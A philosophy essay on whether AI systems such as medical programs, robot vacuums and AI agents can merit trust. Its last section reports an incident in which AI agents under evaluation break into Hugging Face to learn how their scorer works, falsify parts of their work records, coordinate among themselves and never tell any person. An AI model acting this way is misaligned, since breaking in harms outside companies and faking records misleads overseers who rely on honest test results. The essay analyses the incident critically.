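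A patient can trust those people even if she has never met them. In another of Hawley's examples, a friend promises your daughter that she will stay until the end of a party and drive her home. You drink wine and can't fetch your daughter yourself, so you trust the friend to keep a promise she made to someone else. The patient can likewise trust the manufacturer to keep its promises to the clinic. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group, such as a company, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to groups. *Trusting groups* (2023) argues that an account based on commitments can preserve the distinction for groups.

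The repair to Hawley's account of distrust bears on Hatherley's worry about doctors. Hawley defined distrusting someone as believing the person has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. By that definition, a patient who uses the program instead of her doctor distrusts him. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* offers a counterexample. Alice promises to water Ethel's plants, but Ethel asks Alistair instead because he has been having personal problems and getting out of the house would do him good. Ethel doesn't distrust Alice. On the repaired definition, distrust requires reservations about whether the other person will come through. A patient who chooses the program because it is available on Saturdays can still trust her doctor. If she chooses it because he misses more cases than it does, she has a reservation about him, though perhaps a mild one.

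### Obligation and blame

Hatherley also distinguishes two kinds of expectation. We rely on someone when we predict that she will do something, and trust her when we judge that she ought to do it. He adds that trusting a person creates an obligation for her. There are exceptions. A dermatologist, for example, isn't obliged to take out a friend's wisdom teeth just because he trusts her to, since she can't do the job and wouldn't want it. But he says clinicians are obliged to do what patients have entrusted to them.

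On this account, a trusted party must be able to have obligations and to deserve blame for failing to meet them. Hatherley thinks it would be misguided to blame a medical AI if its wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death. We would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible instead. In his view, saying that we trust a medical AI is like saying that we trust the sun to rise.

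*Medical AI* denies that trust by itself creates obligations, which seems right. The eye doctor's duty comes from his role and from having accepted the woman as his patient, and he would have it even if she distrusted him. But Hatherley loses little by giving up the claim that trust creates obligations, because he needs only the judgement that the other party ought to do something, wherever the duty comes from.

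A greater difficulty is that "ought" doesn't always imply blame. The patient may say the program ought to detect her retinopathy, meaning its developers made it for that purpose. A clock that loses ten minutes a day isn't doing what it ought to do, but nobody blames it. Some philosophers think having a function of this sort is enough to make a machine trustworthy, even if it isn't an agent. Hatherley has to show that trust involves the kind of "ought" that can make someone blameworthy.

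### Jones's definition and the fear test

Jones proposes a definition of trustworthiness that doesn't require friendly feelings or a promise. B is trustworthy with respect to A in a certain domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and, if A were to count on her there, she would treat that as a compelling reason to act. A counts on B when A's plans include an expectation about B, and A will be worse off if that expectation is false. A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily, so a trustworthy person either does what A is counting on her to do or has a good excuse.

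The program is more competent than the doctor, so the issue is whether it satisfies the second half of Jones's definition, which requires it to treat your dependence as a reason to act. Jones doesn't require any particular motive for doing so. A friend may do it because she likes you, and a doctor may do it because she is conscientious. Jones allows that there may be no deeper explanation.

Some motives can't play this part, however, and Jones uses fear to show why. Someone who is afraid of you has to keep track of what you expect and try to provide it, so she can look just like a trustworthy person. Jones's test is to suppose she knows that nobody will punish her for letting you down this time. She is still afraid of you in general, but the fact that you are counting on her no longer moves her, because your expectations mattered to her only as a guide to avoiding punishment.

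The test distinguishes the two friends who phone at six. If the brother goes abroad and will never hear about the call, the affectionate friend still phones but the frightened one stays in bed. Jones accepts that there are mixed cases, such as someone who does what a stern but revered father figure expects.

Self-interest fails in a similar way. Hardin holds that people are trustworthy when it is in their own interest to take account of our interests, typically because they want the relationship to continue. In his example from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov both profit from using army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. For Jones, this shows that Trifonov had never treated the officer's dependence on him as a reason to act.

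Removing a threat reveals nothing about the retinal program, because it isn't under one. Its developers may have corrected its errors during training, but afterwards it grades photographs just as well without correction. Removing the patient's dependence is a more revealing test. The program would grade photographs of a woman who died last year exactly as if she were alive and waiting for the result. It therefore lacks the disposition "keyed to A's counting on her" that Jones requires.

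A busy doctor may also grade every photograph in the same way, and Jones accepts that much trustworthy behaviour is routine. But the doctor, unlike the program, is also disposed to respond to a patient's reliance on him. If he is tempted to go home with her photographs unread, the thought that she is relying on him can keep him at his desk. Jones makes a similar point about Kant. His regular walks didn't yet show that he was trustworthy about the time, but he probably was, because he was an obliging man who would have treated his neighbours' reliance as a reason to keep to his routine if he had learned of it.

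### What trust is for

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* considers three objections to judging AI by a definition of trust designed for people: some people do experience trust toward AI, we also trust animals and institutions, and the relationship between people and AI may be distinctive enough to need its own standard. The article answers that the function of trust and trustworthiness is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and that this gives us reason to keep the human standard.

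Jones points out that people can build embankments against a river, but the river can't anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do when it signals that it wants to fight or play. People can also recognise that somebody else's plans depend on them and treat that as a reason to act. This lets us count on others to respond to the fact that we are counting on them. Jones thinks we have the concept of trustworthiness partly to encourage such responses, which is why adults teach children to notice when others are counting on them.

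*(E)-Trust and Its Function* argues that, given what the concept of trust is for, whatever we trust must be able to respond to trust. Animals and institutions could respond, it argues, but narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, cannot. It concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible. Al's shorter piece for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, uses the examples of following Netflix's recommendations and navigating with Google Maps. It argues that using such systems without knowing exactly how they work doesn't show that we have started to trust them.

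The argument deals well with the first two complaints. People may trust a program that doesn't merit trust, just as they may fear a harmless spider. We can trust a clinic, even though it isn't a human being, if it responds to the fact that patients depend on it. The third complaint is harder to dismiss, because a concept that developed for one purpose can come to serve another.

Animals are also a difficult case for Jones's own account, because she holds that only humans can reason about someone else's dependence. A guide dog that stops at a kerb may be responding to its owner's need or only to its training. If the dog counts as responsive to trust, responsiveness must require less than Jones's definition does, and more machines might qualify.

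### Does the argument cover every AI?

Hatherley says that AI systems lack motivation entirely and infers that they cannot merit trust. If trust requires goodwill, a commitment, or responsiveness to dependency, the inference holds for the retinal program, which has none of these. But Hatherley draws his conclusion about AI in general, which requires the further premise that no AI system could ever have them.

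Hardin, whom Hatherley quotes, comes close to such a premise. He says he would not trust, in the usual sense, a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. It isn't obvious why. If the objection is that somebody else gave the automaton its concern for him, it applies equally to a doctor whose parents and teachers made her conscientious. A better reason might be that such an automaton can respond to the fact that someone is counting on it only in ways its programmers laid down in advance.

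Suppose the developers of the retinal program add a box for staff to tick when no doctor will check the result. If they tick it, the program refers more doubtful cases to a specialist. Its output now depends on whether the patient is relying on it alone, but that hardly makes it trustworthy in Jones's sense. The tick has one fixed effect. A person who treats someone's dependence as a reason can weigh it against other reasons and notice it when nobody has ticked a box. She can also work out what the other person needs, which Jones says often takes considerable social ability.

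These are differences in ability, and some AI systems have more of the relevant abilities than others. Jones's definition doesn't specify what B has to be made of, so although it rules out the retinal program and others like it, it doesn't rule out every possible AI. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* likewise limits its conclusion to narrow systems. Whether agents built on language models treat a user's dependence as a reason depends on how they behave and why.

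Hatherley's requirement of blameworthiness might exclude systems that Jones's definition admits. A small child can respond to the fact that someone is counting on him, even though nobody would yet hold him fully responsible for failing. An AI system might be like the child, in which case we could trust it on Jones's account but not on Hatherley's.

### Trusting the people behind the program

Durán and Pozzi survey several ways in which defenders of trust in AI have tried to avoid these requirements. Starke and colleagues claim that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, and compare these systems to the Berlin key, which people can't take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key's design helps keep the door locked, they regard it as an agent in a weak sense. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this kind of agency is enough to support the expectations involved in trust. Their doubt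 seems justified, since a key doesn't respond to anyone's dependence, and the reasoning that makes it an agent would also make a bookshelf one.

For Ferrario and colleagues, the simplest form of trust in a system is relying on it without continuing to monitor it. Their account leaves out goodwill and obligation. A doctor might first compare the program's grades with her own and, after enough good results, stop checking. This captures part of what we mean by trust, since someone who keeps checking on a friend doesn't fully trust him. But Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should require constant monitoring, when people rely on chairs, for example, without monitoring them.

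Nickel (2022) gives a more promising reply in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*. He describes trust in medical AI as giving a program discretionary authority, so that clinicians let it settle certain medical questions. They expect it to work and believe that it ought to. Its developers, not the program itself, are obliged to make it work, and clinicians trust them through the program. So a patient who says she trusts the program may be right, if she is speaking loosely about the people responsible for it.

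Nickel's account explains why people feel that someone has wronged them when a medical system fails. But on this account the program itself has no obligations, so Hatherley's main point still holds. Sutrop goes further, arguing that trust in AI is really trust in the individuals and institutions responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. That limits what we can trust developers to guarantee, but we can still trust them to test the system honestly and withdraw it if it starts to fail.

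Other critics object to the consequences of trusting AI. Joanna Bryson warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming their software, and DeCamp and Tilburt fear that talk of trusting AI will erode patients' moral trust in doctors. Both dangers may be real, and they are reasons to discourage trust in AI, just as the clinic's bonus was a reason to encourage it. But they are the wrong kind of reason to conclude that such trust is unfitting, because they have no bearing on whether a program merits it.

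*Medical AI* suggests that the dispute matters little, because what we mostly want from medical AI is reliability. This is hard to deny as far as the grade is concerned. The patient should prefer the program that misses 3 cases in 100 to the doctor who misses 8, even if only the doctor is trustworthy in Jones's sense.

But she may be counting on the clinic to protect her sight, not only to grade her photographs. If this year's photograph shows no retinopathy but a dark patch that could be a tumour, the program will correctly report no retinopathy. Once doctors no longer look at the photographs, nobody at the clinic will notice the patch.

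## Robot vacuum cleaners and the view that a function can make a machine trustworthy

A woman buys a robot vacuum cleaner and sets it to run every afternoon while she is at work. For the first week she checks behind the sofa when she gets home. Then she stops, and she would say she trusts the robot to clean the flat. The robot has no goodwill toward her and has made no commitment, so Baier and Hawley would say she only relies on it.

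Many people talk as she does. Viehoff (2023) observes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that we say we trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, don't trust a vacuum robot to clean properly, and wonder whether we can trust a phone battery to last through a run. He also cites studies by Ullman and Malle in which most people seemed untroubled when asked to judge how trustworthy artificial agents were.

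Philosophers who think that only agents can be trusted usually explain talk of trusting a robot in one of two ways. The woman may be speaking metaphorically, as when a lecturer complains that his laptop loves to crash while he is teaching, or she may be wrongly attributing a mind to the robot. But she knows that it has no mind, and she doesn't intend a metaphor. Perhaps she means what she says, and a machine can merit trust because it has a function.

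### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A babysitter is obliged to watch the children and feed them, and the more strongly he is disposed to do these things, the more trustworthy he is, whatever his motives. Calling him "a trustworthy babysitter" means that his disposition is close enough to the maximum for enough of his duties. How close it must be, and for which duties, depends on who is speaking and what they care about.

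To apply this definition to machines, Simion and Kelp need machines to have obligations, and they derive these from functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should work. A heart that doesn't beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, and we can say so without assuming it has a mind.

A function can come from a designer's intentions or from a history of success. Simion and Kelp call the second kind "etiological". Pumping blood is an etiological function of the heart, because it benefited our ancestors and this helps explain why hearts still exist. Cutting is a function of both kinds for a knife. The knife's maker intended it to cut, and people still make knives partly because earlier ones cut well enough to benefit their users.

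The same reasoning applies to the robot vacuum cleaner. Cleaning floors is its function both because its designers meant it to do that and because earlier models benefited their owners by cleaning floors, which led companies to keep making them. In normal conditions, such as a charged battery and no loose cables, it should cover the floor it can reach and pick up the dirt. The more strongly it is disposed to do this, the more trustworthy it is as a floor cleaner.

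Suppose a manufacturer programs a cheaper robot vacuum to skip the edges of every room to save battery power. The robot does exactly what its designers intended. Simion and Kelp discuss a more serious case, a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. Someone might extend Hawley's account to AI by saying that a machine's commitments are whatever its design specifies. This program would then meet all its commitments and be as trustworthy as one that finds the tumours. Simion and Kelp avoid this result by giving a machine's etiological function priority over its design. Cancer-diagnosis programs exist because they find tumours, so a program that can't find simple ones fails in its obligations even though it works as designed. The robot that skips the edges fails in the same way.

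They also use a self-driving car to argue against Hawley, who allows that people can be trustworthy by taking on few commitments. A car that never committed to driving anyone anywhere would never break a commitment, but it would hardly be trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion's account also separates trustworthiness from mere reliability. Suppose the robot starts at three every afternoon, and the noise always wakes the man downstairs from his nap in time to fetch his son from school. He can rely on it to wake him. But waking people isn't its function, so if it runs more quietly after a repair and he oversleeps, it hasn't failed at anything. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to four critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that a machine's function can supply the "ought" that separates trusting someone to do something from merely predicting that she will.

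A machine can also succeed by luck. If the robot's suction has failed and the floor is clean only because a draught blew the dust out of the door, the robot hasn't worked in the way that normally gets floors clean. The owner's expectation comes true, as the sleeper's did when her friend misdialled, but the robot doesn't merit the owner's trust. Such flukes are rare, so a robot that merits trust as a floor cleaner will nearly always clean floors reliably. Beyond a success rate, a function mainly provides a standard for what counts as success.

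This standard helps assess governments' and companies' lists of the properties that trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp complain that these lists come without a reason for including one property rather than another. On their account, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to fulfil its obligations. A program that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because people need to know why a lender refused them a mortgage. A diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

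### Does a function create an obligation?

According to Kelp and Simion, Dong-yong Choi objects that a machine may have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. They reply that their account doesn't require the machine to be obliged to do so. A satnav that nobody installs never guides anyone, but it violates no obligation, because it has to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions.

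This reply clarifies what a machine is supposed to do but doesn't show that it is obliged to do it. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, considers the related complaint that obligations require a human psychology just as much as goodwill does, but thinks it is uncharitable. Simion and Kelp need only the sense of "should" in "a heart should pump blood". To reject that, we would have to deny either that machines have functions or that functions generate norms.

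Carter is right that this "should" is harmless, but it is also weak. A heart that stops has failed as a heart without wronging the person, whereas an eye doctor who never looks at a patient's photographs has both failed as a doctor and wronged the patient. Using "obligation" for both cases makes the robot seem more like the doctor than it is.

Choi also argues that someone disposed to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who does only his duty, even if both fulfil their obligations equally well. Kelp and Simion answer with two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents might prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, parents might well call it more trustworthy, but only because nurseries ought to feed children healthily anyway. This seems right, since going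 beyond duty usually shows generosity rather than trustworthiness.

According to Kelp and Simion, Fei Song objects that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so if we can trust AI systems, they can betray us, which seems absurd. Song suggests that we trust networks of people and machines, in which the people supply the goodwill. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable.

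They also deny that betrayal by a machine is absurd. If betraying someone means failing to do what she was entitled to expect, a machine can do it. If betrayal requires more than that, and machines are incapable of it, then people who say they trust their own car but not their neighbour's rusty one are mistaken, and Song has to explain why the mistake is so common. They add that trust may not require the possibility of betrayal, since believers can trust God, as in the United States motto "In God we trust", while thinking that God could never betray them.

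The motto is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it doesn't help much with vacuum cleaners. Believers think God is too good to betray them, whereas the robot can't betray its owner because it has no loyalty to break. She may be annoyed when it leaves dust under the bed, and think it should have cleaned there, but this is not what Baier meant by betrayal.

Kelp and Simion also argue, more practically, that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, because AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do and patients will suffer if they don't trust these systems. But the benefits of trusting a diagnostic program, like the clinic's bonus, are the wrong kind of reason to conclude that it merits trust. Its ability to find cancers might be the right kind, though Hatherley would say that this ability justifies only reliance.

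### A recommender that does its job

Carter thinks the account works for programs that diagnose cancer because developers select them for accuracy, adjusting each program until it identifies tumours correctly. That accuracy also explains why people keep using them. Their etiological function is therefore to represent the world correctly, which Carter calls a representational function. FaceNet, which recognises faces, has a representational function too.

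Most AI systems, however, exist for reasons other than accuracy. DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to write useful code. Carter described ChatGPT in early 2023 as a system OpenAI had optimised for fluent conversation, even where fluency conflicted with accuracy. YouTube optimises its recommender to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. If one video is closer to what a viewer has been watching but another is more likely to keep her on the site, the system recommends the second. Carter cites research suggesting that this is partly why it recommends so many conspiracy videos.

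Carter thinks Simion and Kelp's account has a problem whether it counts all functions as relevant to trustworthiness or only representational ones. If all functions count, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even if it does so with conspiracy videos. Carter considers it a paradigm of an untrustworthy system. If only representational functions count, the recommender doesn't qualify as trustworthy, but neither do AlphaCode and most other AI systems. Simion and Kelp would then have no way to distinguish a useful coding program from a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories.

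Kelp and Simion agree that AlphaCode should be able to qualify, so they count all functions. They accept that the recommender may be maximally trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. It isn't trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because preventing them isn't its function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. In their view, the conspiracy videos are a reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

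Rune Nyrup, who shares Carter's worry, proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender might pass this test too, if the practice exists to recommend watchable videos. Nyrup could count only practices that benefit everyone, but then recommending videos on YouTube might not be a social practice. Kelp and Simion also reject the idea that moral norms apply to any machine with a humanlike role in a practice, since those norms would then apply to the factory machines that replaced workers.

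The gang member example suggests a better answer to Carter. He merits his boss's trust, but not the trust of the man he has been sent to kill. Similarly, the recommender may merit YouTube's trust to keep people watching. But a viewer's trust in it to find her accurate videos about vaccines is unfitting, because that isn't its function. On this answer, a user learns little from hearing that an AI system is "trustworthy" until she knows what its developers selected it for and who benefits. Robot vacuum cleaners seldom raise this problem, because their manufacturers profit mainly by selling people machines that clean their floors.

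Defining a program's function by its past successes can also leave people out. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) note in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that some programs for detecting skin cancer have performed significantly worse on dark skin. Suppose these programs survived because they worked well for their early patients, most of whom had light skin. If, as Carter explains the term, "normal conditions" are the conditions of those past successes, a patient with dark skin may fall outside them. The program could then miss her cancer without violating any obligation. Simion and Kelp could reply that the program's function is to find cancer in whoever uses it, but this reply seems to rest on what the program ought to do for people rather than on its history.

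### A separate kind of trust for machines

A program can do well in tests and still be unfair, or so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues think we need a notion of trustworthy AI that covers these faults as well as unreliability. Gambetta's approach leaves out unfairness and opacity, while accounts based on motives don't allow us to call any machine trustworthy.

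They propose that trust in AI and trust in people are two different notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more that gives some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome. For example, someone climbing a rickety ladder asks a colleague to hold it. The colleague might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose, which provides some assurance. For AI, features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight are supposed to provide this assurance.

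One could avoid the argument over trust by calling such systems "reliable and fair". Zanotti and colleagues object that the notion of reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. But one of their own examples is relying on a seat belt in an accident, when people are very vulnerable.

They also refuse to extend their notion to lifts and thermostats. They argue that AI systems are different because these systems make decisions that hugely affect people's lives, often without human guidance and in ways that are hard to inspect. A robot vacuum cleaner may be fairly independent, but its decisions matter little, so the notion probably doesn't apply to it. Someone could therefore defend the notion of trustworthy AI and still agree with Baier about vacuum cleaners.

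### Choosing a concept of trust

Viehoff suggests asking which concept of trust it would be best to have, instead of what trust really is. He thinks a good concept must distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and help people cooperate, account for our feelings when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He then compares accounts on which only agents can be trusted with broader ones, such as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's. Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude". A climber who trusts her rope doesn't ask whether it will hold, and tends to dismiss the question if it comes up. The woman with the robot has trusted it in this sense since she stopped looking behind the sofa.

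Feelings of betrayal seem to favour the agent-only accounts. Viehoff replies that betrayal is too strong a word even for many failures of trust between people. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't appear, he is only slightly annoyed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert, however, feels more than disappointment. Viehoff thinks such cases all involve the sudden reversal of something the person had taken for granted. But he is annoyed with the student, who could at least have sent a message, and people don't expect that of a bow.

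Viehoff concludes that neither concept is clearly better, as long as everyone uses the same one and knows which one it is. In practice people may mix them up, and Al and other critics fear that they will hold AI responsible for failures instead of the companies behind it. Viehoff answers that we could prevent this confusion by changing what people mean by "trust" instead of telling them not to apply the word to machines. He also cites evidence from Malle and Ullman that people who think AI can be trustworthy are no more likely to hold it fully responsible.

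Viehoff's main argument for a broad concept of trust concerns distrust. If only agents can be trusted, only agents can be distrusted, and all we can do with a machine that seems suspect is decide not to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this is a serious loss when large companies make technology that is hard to understand and hard to avoid. Distrust would let people keep an emotional distance from such technology and even resent it. Expressing distrust might also push designers to do better, much as the parents hoped lending their son the car would make him more responsible.

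Viehoff acknowledges that distrust can be useful without being fitting, and his case for resenting machines depends entirely on the resentment being useful. If resentment of vacuum cleaners spread, manufacturers might take more care, but the resentment would still be misplaced, because the machines have wronged nobody. A broader account such as Nguyen's allows a calmer kind of distrust, in which a person keeps questioning whether a machine will perform, and a robot that has twice missed the kitchen merits this kind of distrust.

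A philosopher who thinks only agents can be trusted or distrusted can still recommend the same vigilance, but call it wariness, and can distrust the manufacturer as well. Agent-only accounts therefore change what we call our attitude to machines more than they change the attitude. The word may still matter, since a company could dismiss a customer's complaint by saying that she could only have relied on its product, not trusted it.

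### Distrusting a machine that works

The robot that missed the kitchen merits distrust because it works badly. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can also be appropriate when a system works well. They imagine a program that estimates a person's risk of various illnesses. Independent agencies have certified it, but a health insurer uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. They think she may be justified in distrusting it, for instance because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate her risk. Her distrust is a stance toward a particular use of the program rather than toward a property of the program. If her doctor used the same program to decide which tests she needed, she might have no reason to distrust it.

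Paaßen and colleagues call this stance "healthy", a word that covers several of the questions we distinguished earlier. They say that the customer's distrust can be justified even if the insurer doesn't overestimate anyone's risk. Insofar as she distrusts the insurer to score her honestly, she is then like the swimmer who fears the replica shark, since her evidence supports an attitude that doesn't fit. But if she distrusts the insurer to use the score in her interest, her distrust fits even when the score is accurate, because the insurer uses it to charge her more. They also say that healthy distrust may help people supervise AI, which would make it useful without showing that it fits.

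They recognise that not everyone can exercise healthy distrust. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis has to trust her own experience instead, and many people lack such experience. Others have grounds for distrust but can't act on it, because their employer or the welfare office requires them to use the system.

### Credibility

People who ask a language model for medical or financial advice may have no experience to compare it with. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposes that these models should be credible as well as trustworthy. A credible expert knows her field and is truthful, but she doesn't need goodwill. Trustworthy advice has to take into account everything that matters for the good of the people asking, whereas credible advice only supplies expert information relevant to their decision. The hiker's tool could therefore be credible, even though it didn't warn that the shorter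 path was exposed.

Truthfulness seems to raise the same difficulty as goodwill, since Löschke describes it as an orientation toward truth, and a language model may not have one. He responds by restating truthfulness as requirements on the model's behavior. The model must not nudge people toward a particular choice, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks.

These requirements can conflict with a function that comes from selection. If a chatbot stays in use because people enjoy talking to it, flattering them might be part of its function. On Simion and Kelp's account, a chatbot that flattered its users would then be trustworthy in that respect, but by Löschke's standard it would not be credible. Even a credible AI merits a more limited response than full trust. Löschke thinks people should treat an AI's advice as one reason among others and not let it replace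 their own reasons, so that they keep meaningful control over their decisions.

### Whether it is the trust that Jones described

The robot isn't trustworthy in Jones's sense because, like the retinal program, it doesn't treat its owner's dependence as a reason to act. Simion and Kelp derive the robot's obligations from its design and from the success of earlier robots, so those obligations aren't to her in particular.

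Trusting the robot is still more than estimating how likely it is to clean the floor, because its owner also thinks that it should. Jones's matching rule allows this modest kind of trust if we pair it with an equally modest kind of trustworthiness. The owner's trust is then fitting if the robot is disposed to do what it is for. But this is a different attitude from the one Jones described, even if we call both trust.

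The difference matters when the owner needs something that isn't part of the robot's function. Suppose she loses an earring on the carpet. A human cleaner who knew about it would look for it before vacuuming. A robot that is working exactly as it should will suck it up.

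## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't tell it about her earring, but she could tell an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a long task on its own by running programs and using other software. If she asked an agent to clear old files off her laptop and mentioned that her thesis was somewhere among them, it could reply that it would find the thesis before deleting anything, and then do that. It would seem to be responding to the fact that she was counting on it, which the vacuum cleaner and the retinal program can't do.

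However, the agent might be responding to something other than her dependence. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An agent usually scores well by doing what the user needs. So an agent that treats her dependence as a reason to act will save the thesis, but so will one that does whatever it expects to score well. Jones distinguishes the affectionate friend from the frightened one by supposing that the threat has gone. To distinguish the two agents, we need a case in which an agent can score well without doing what the user needs, and OpenAI accidentally created one in July 2026.

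### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The agent is told it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model.

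OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. From 8 July, some began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some got onto the internet. Two people from METR, an AI-testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public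 can use.

METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning traces, the text that a model writes for itself as it works. One agent had written, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample of transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. By contrast, early reports made the attack sound like an innocent mistake, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

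### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which an AI model would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They went to Hugging Face hoping to learn how this check worked so they could get past it.

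OpenAI hadn't included the check in its version of the test, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had little time to check these classifications. The motives also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had treated it, and agents with either motive were trying to get a pass mark.

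OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do, and it could have learned that from an honest failure as well as from a success. An agent that reported that its task was impossible would also have helped OpenAI find the broken tasks. If the agents had treated OpenAI's dependence on them as a compelling reason, they would have tried the intended flaw and then said that it didn't work.

Hugging Face, unlike OpenAI, probably had no expectations about these agents in particular, so it wasn't counting on them in Jones's sense. It was relying on strangers in general not to break in. The agents wronged the company, if they can wrong anyone, but they didn't let it down as they let down OpenAI.

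### How far this resembles the fear test

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, apparently as trials. The agents already had the flag but held it back because they expected to be caught. Many would probably have handed it in if they had known that nobody would check. The friend who phones at six because he is afraid of the brother is similar. He wants the brother to believe that he phoned, so a forged phone bill would do just as well, and he stays in bed once the brother has gone abroad.

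The chance that a person was watching seems to have made little difference to how the agents behaved, whereas someone who behaves well only out of fear is careful about what the people he fears can see. The agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they aimed to hide from people, and OpenAI also found little evidence of it. They discussed their cheating openly in reasoning traces that OpenAI's staff could read.

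A second difference is that the frightened friend is still afraid when he picks up the phone, whereas much of a score's effect on an agent comes earlier, in training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases where it had rewarded cheating. One agent, asked to recreate software it wasn't allowed to see, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a good score. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

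This explains where the agents' habits came from, but it doesn't show that they were pursuing a score. A girl whose parents pay her to practise the piano may come to play out of love for music, or just out of habit. If she kept playing after the payments stopped, we would know she wasn't doing it for the money, but not whether she was doing it from love or habit. An agent that behaved well after learning that nothing would score it might likewise be acting from habit. To show that it was responding to its user, we would also have to see whether it behaved differently when nobody was depending on it.

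### Promises between agents

What the agents did for one another is the hardest evidence to explain as a simple pursuit of scores. Several experiments on the message board required an agent to risk ruining its own task so that others could learn from the result. METR describes one agent that promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, since the result might "save hundreds". In its trace, the reluctant agent mentions a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget, then fairness and the value of the experiment to the others, and concludes, "We'll honor." The investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

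If a person had written this, we would say that she treated others' reliance on her as a compelling reason to act. The agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that used the others' work without contributing.

A less flattering explanation is that many of the volunteers had little to lose by sacrificing themselves, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the calculated flag. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still hoped to pass, had proposed a risky experiment but removed its part minutes before it finished, because the danger to its own result seemed too great.

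The helpfulness may also have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and believes the improvised message board grew out of this. But the agents could have learned to help in training and still have really been responding to one another. The stronger doubt is whether an agent that writes about fairness is moved by fairness, and that doubt applies to everything in the traces.

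Jones defines a person as trustworthy with respect to someone in particular. If the agents were moved by other agents' dependence on them, they could therefore have been trustworthy toward those agents but not toward OpenAI, just as the gang member merited his boss's trust but not his victim's. They did little for human beings. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the hacking, but none did. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task. Others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one.

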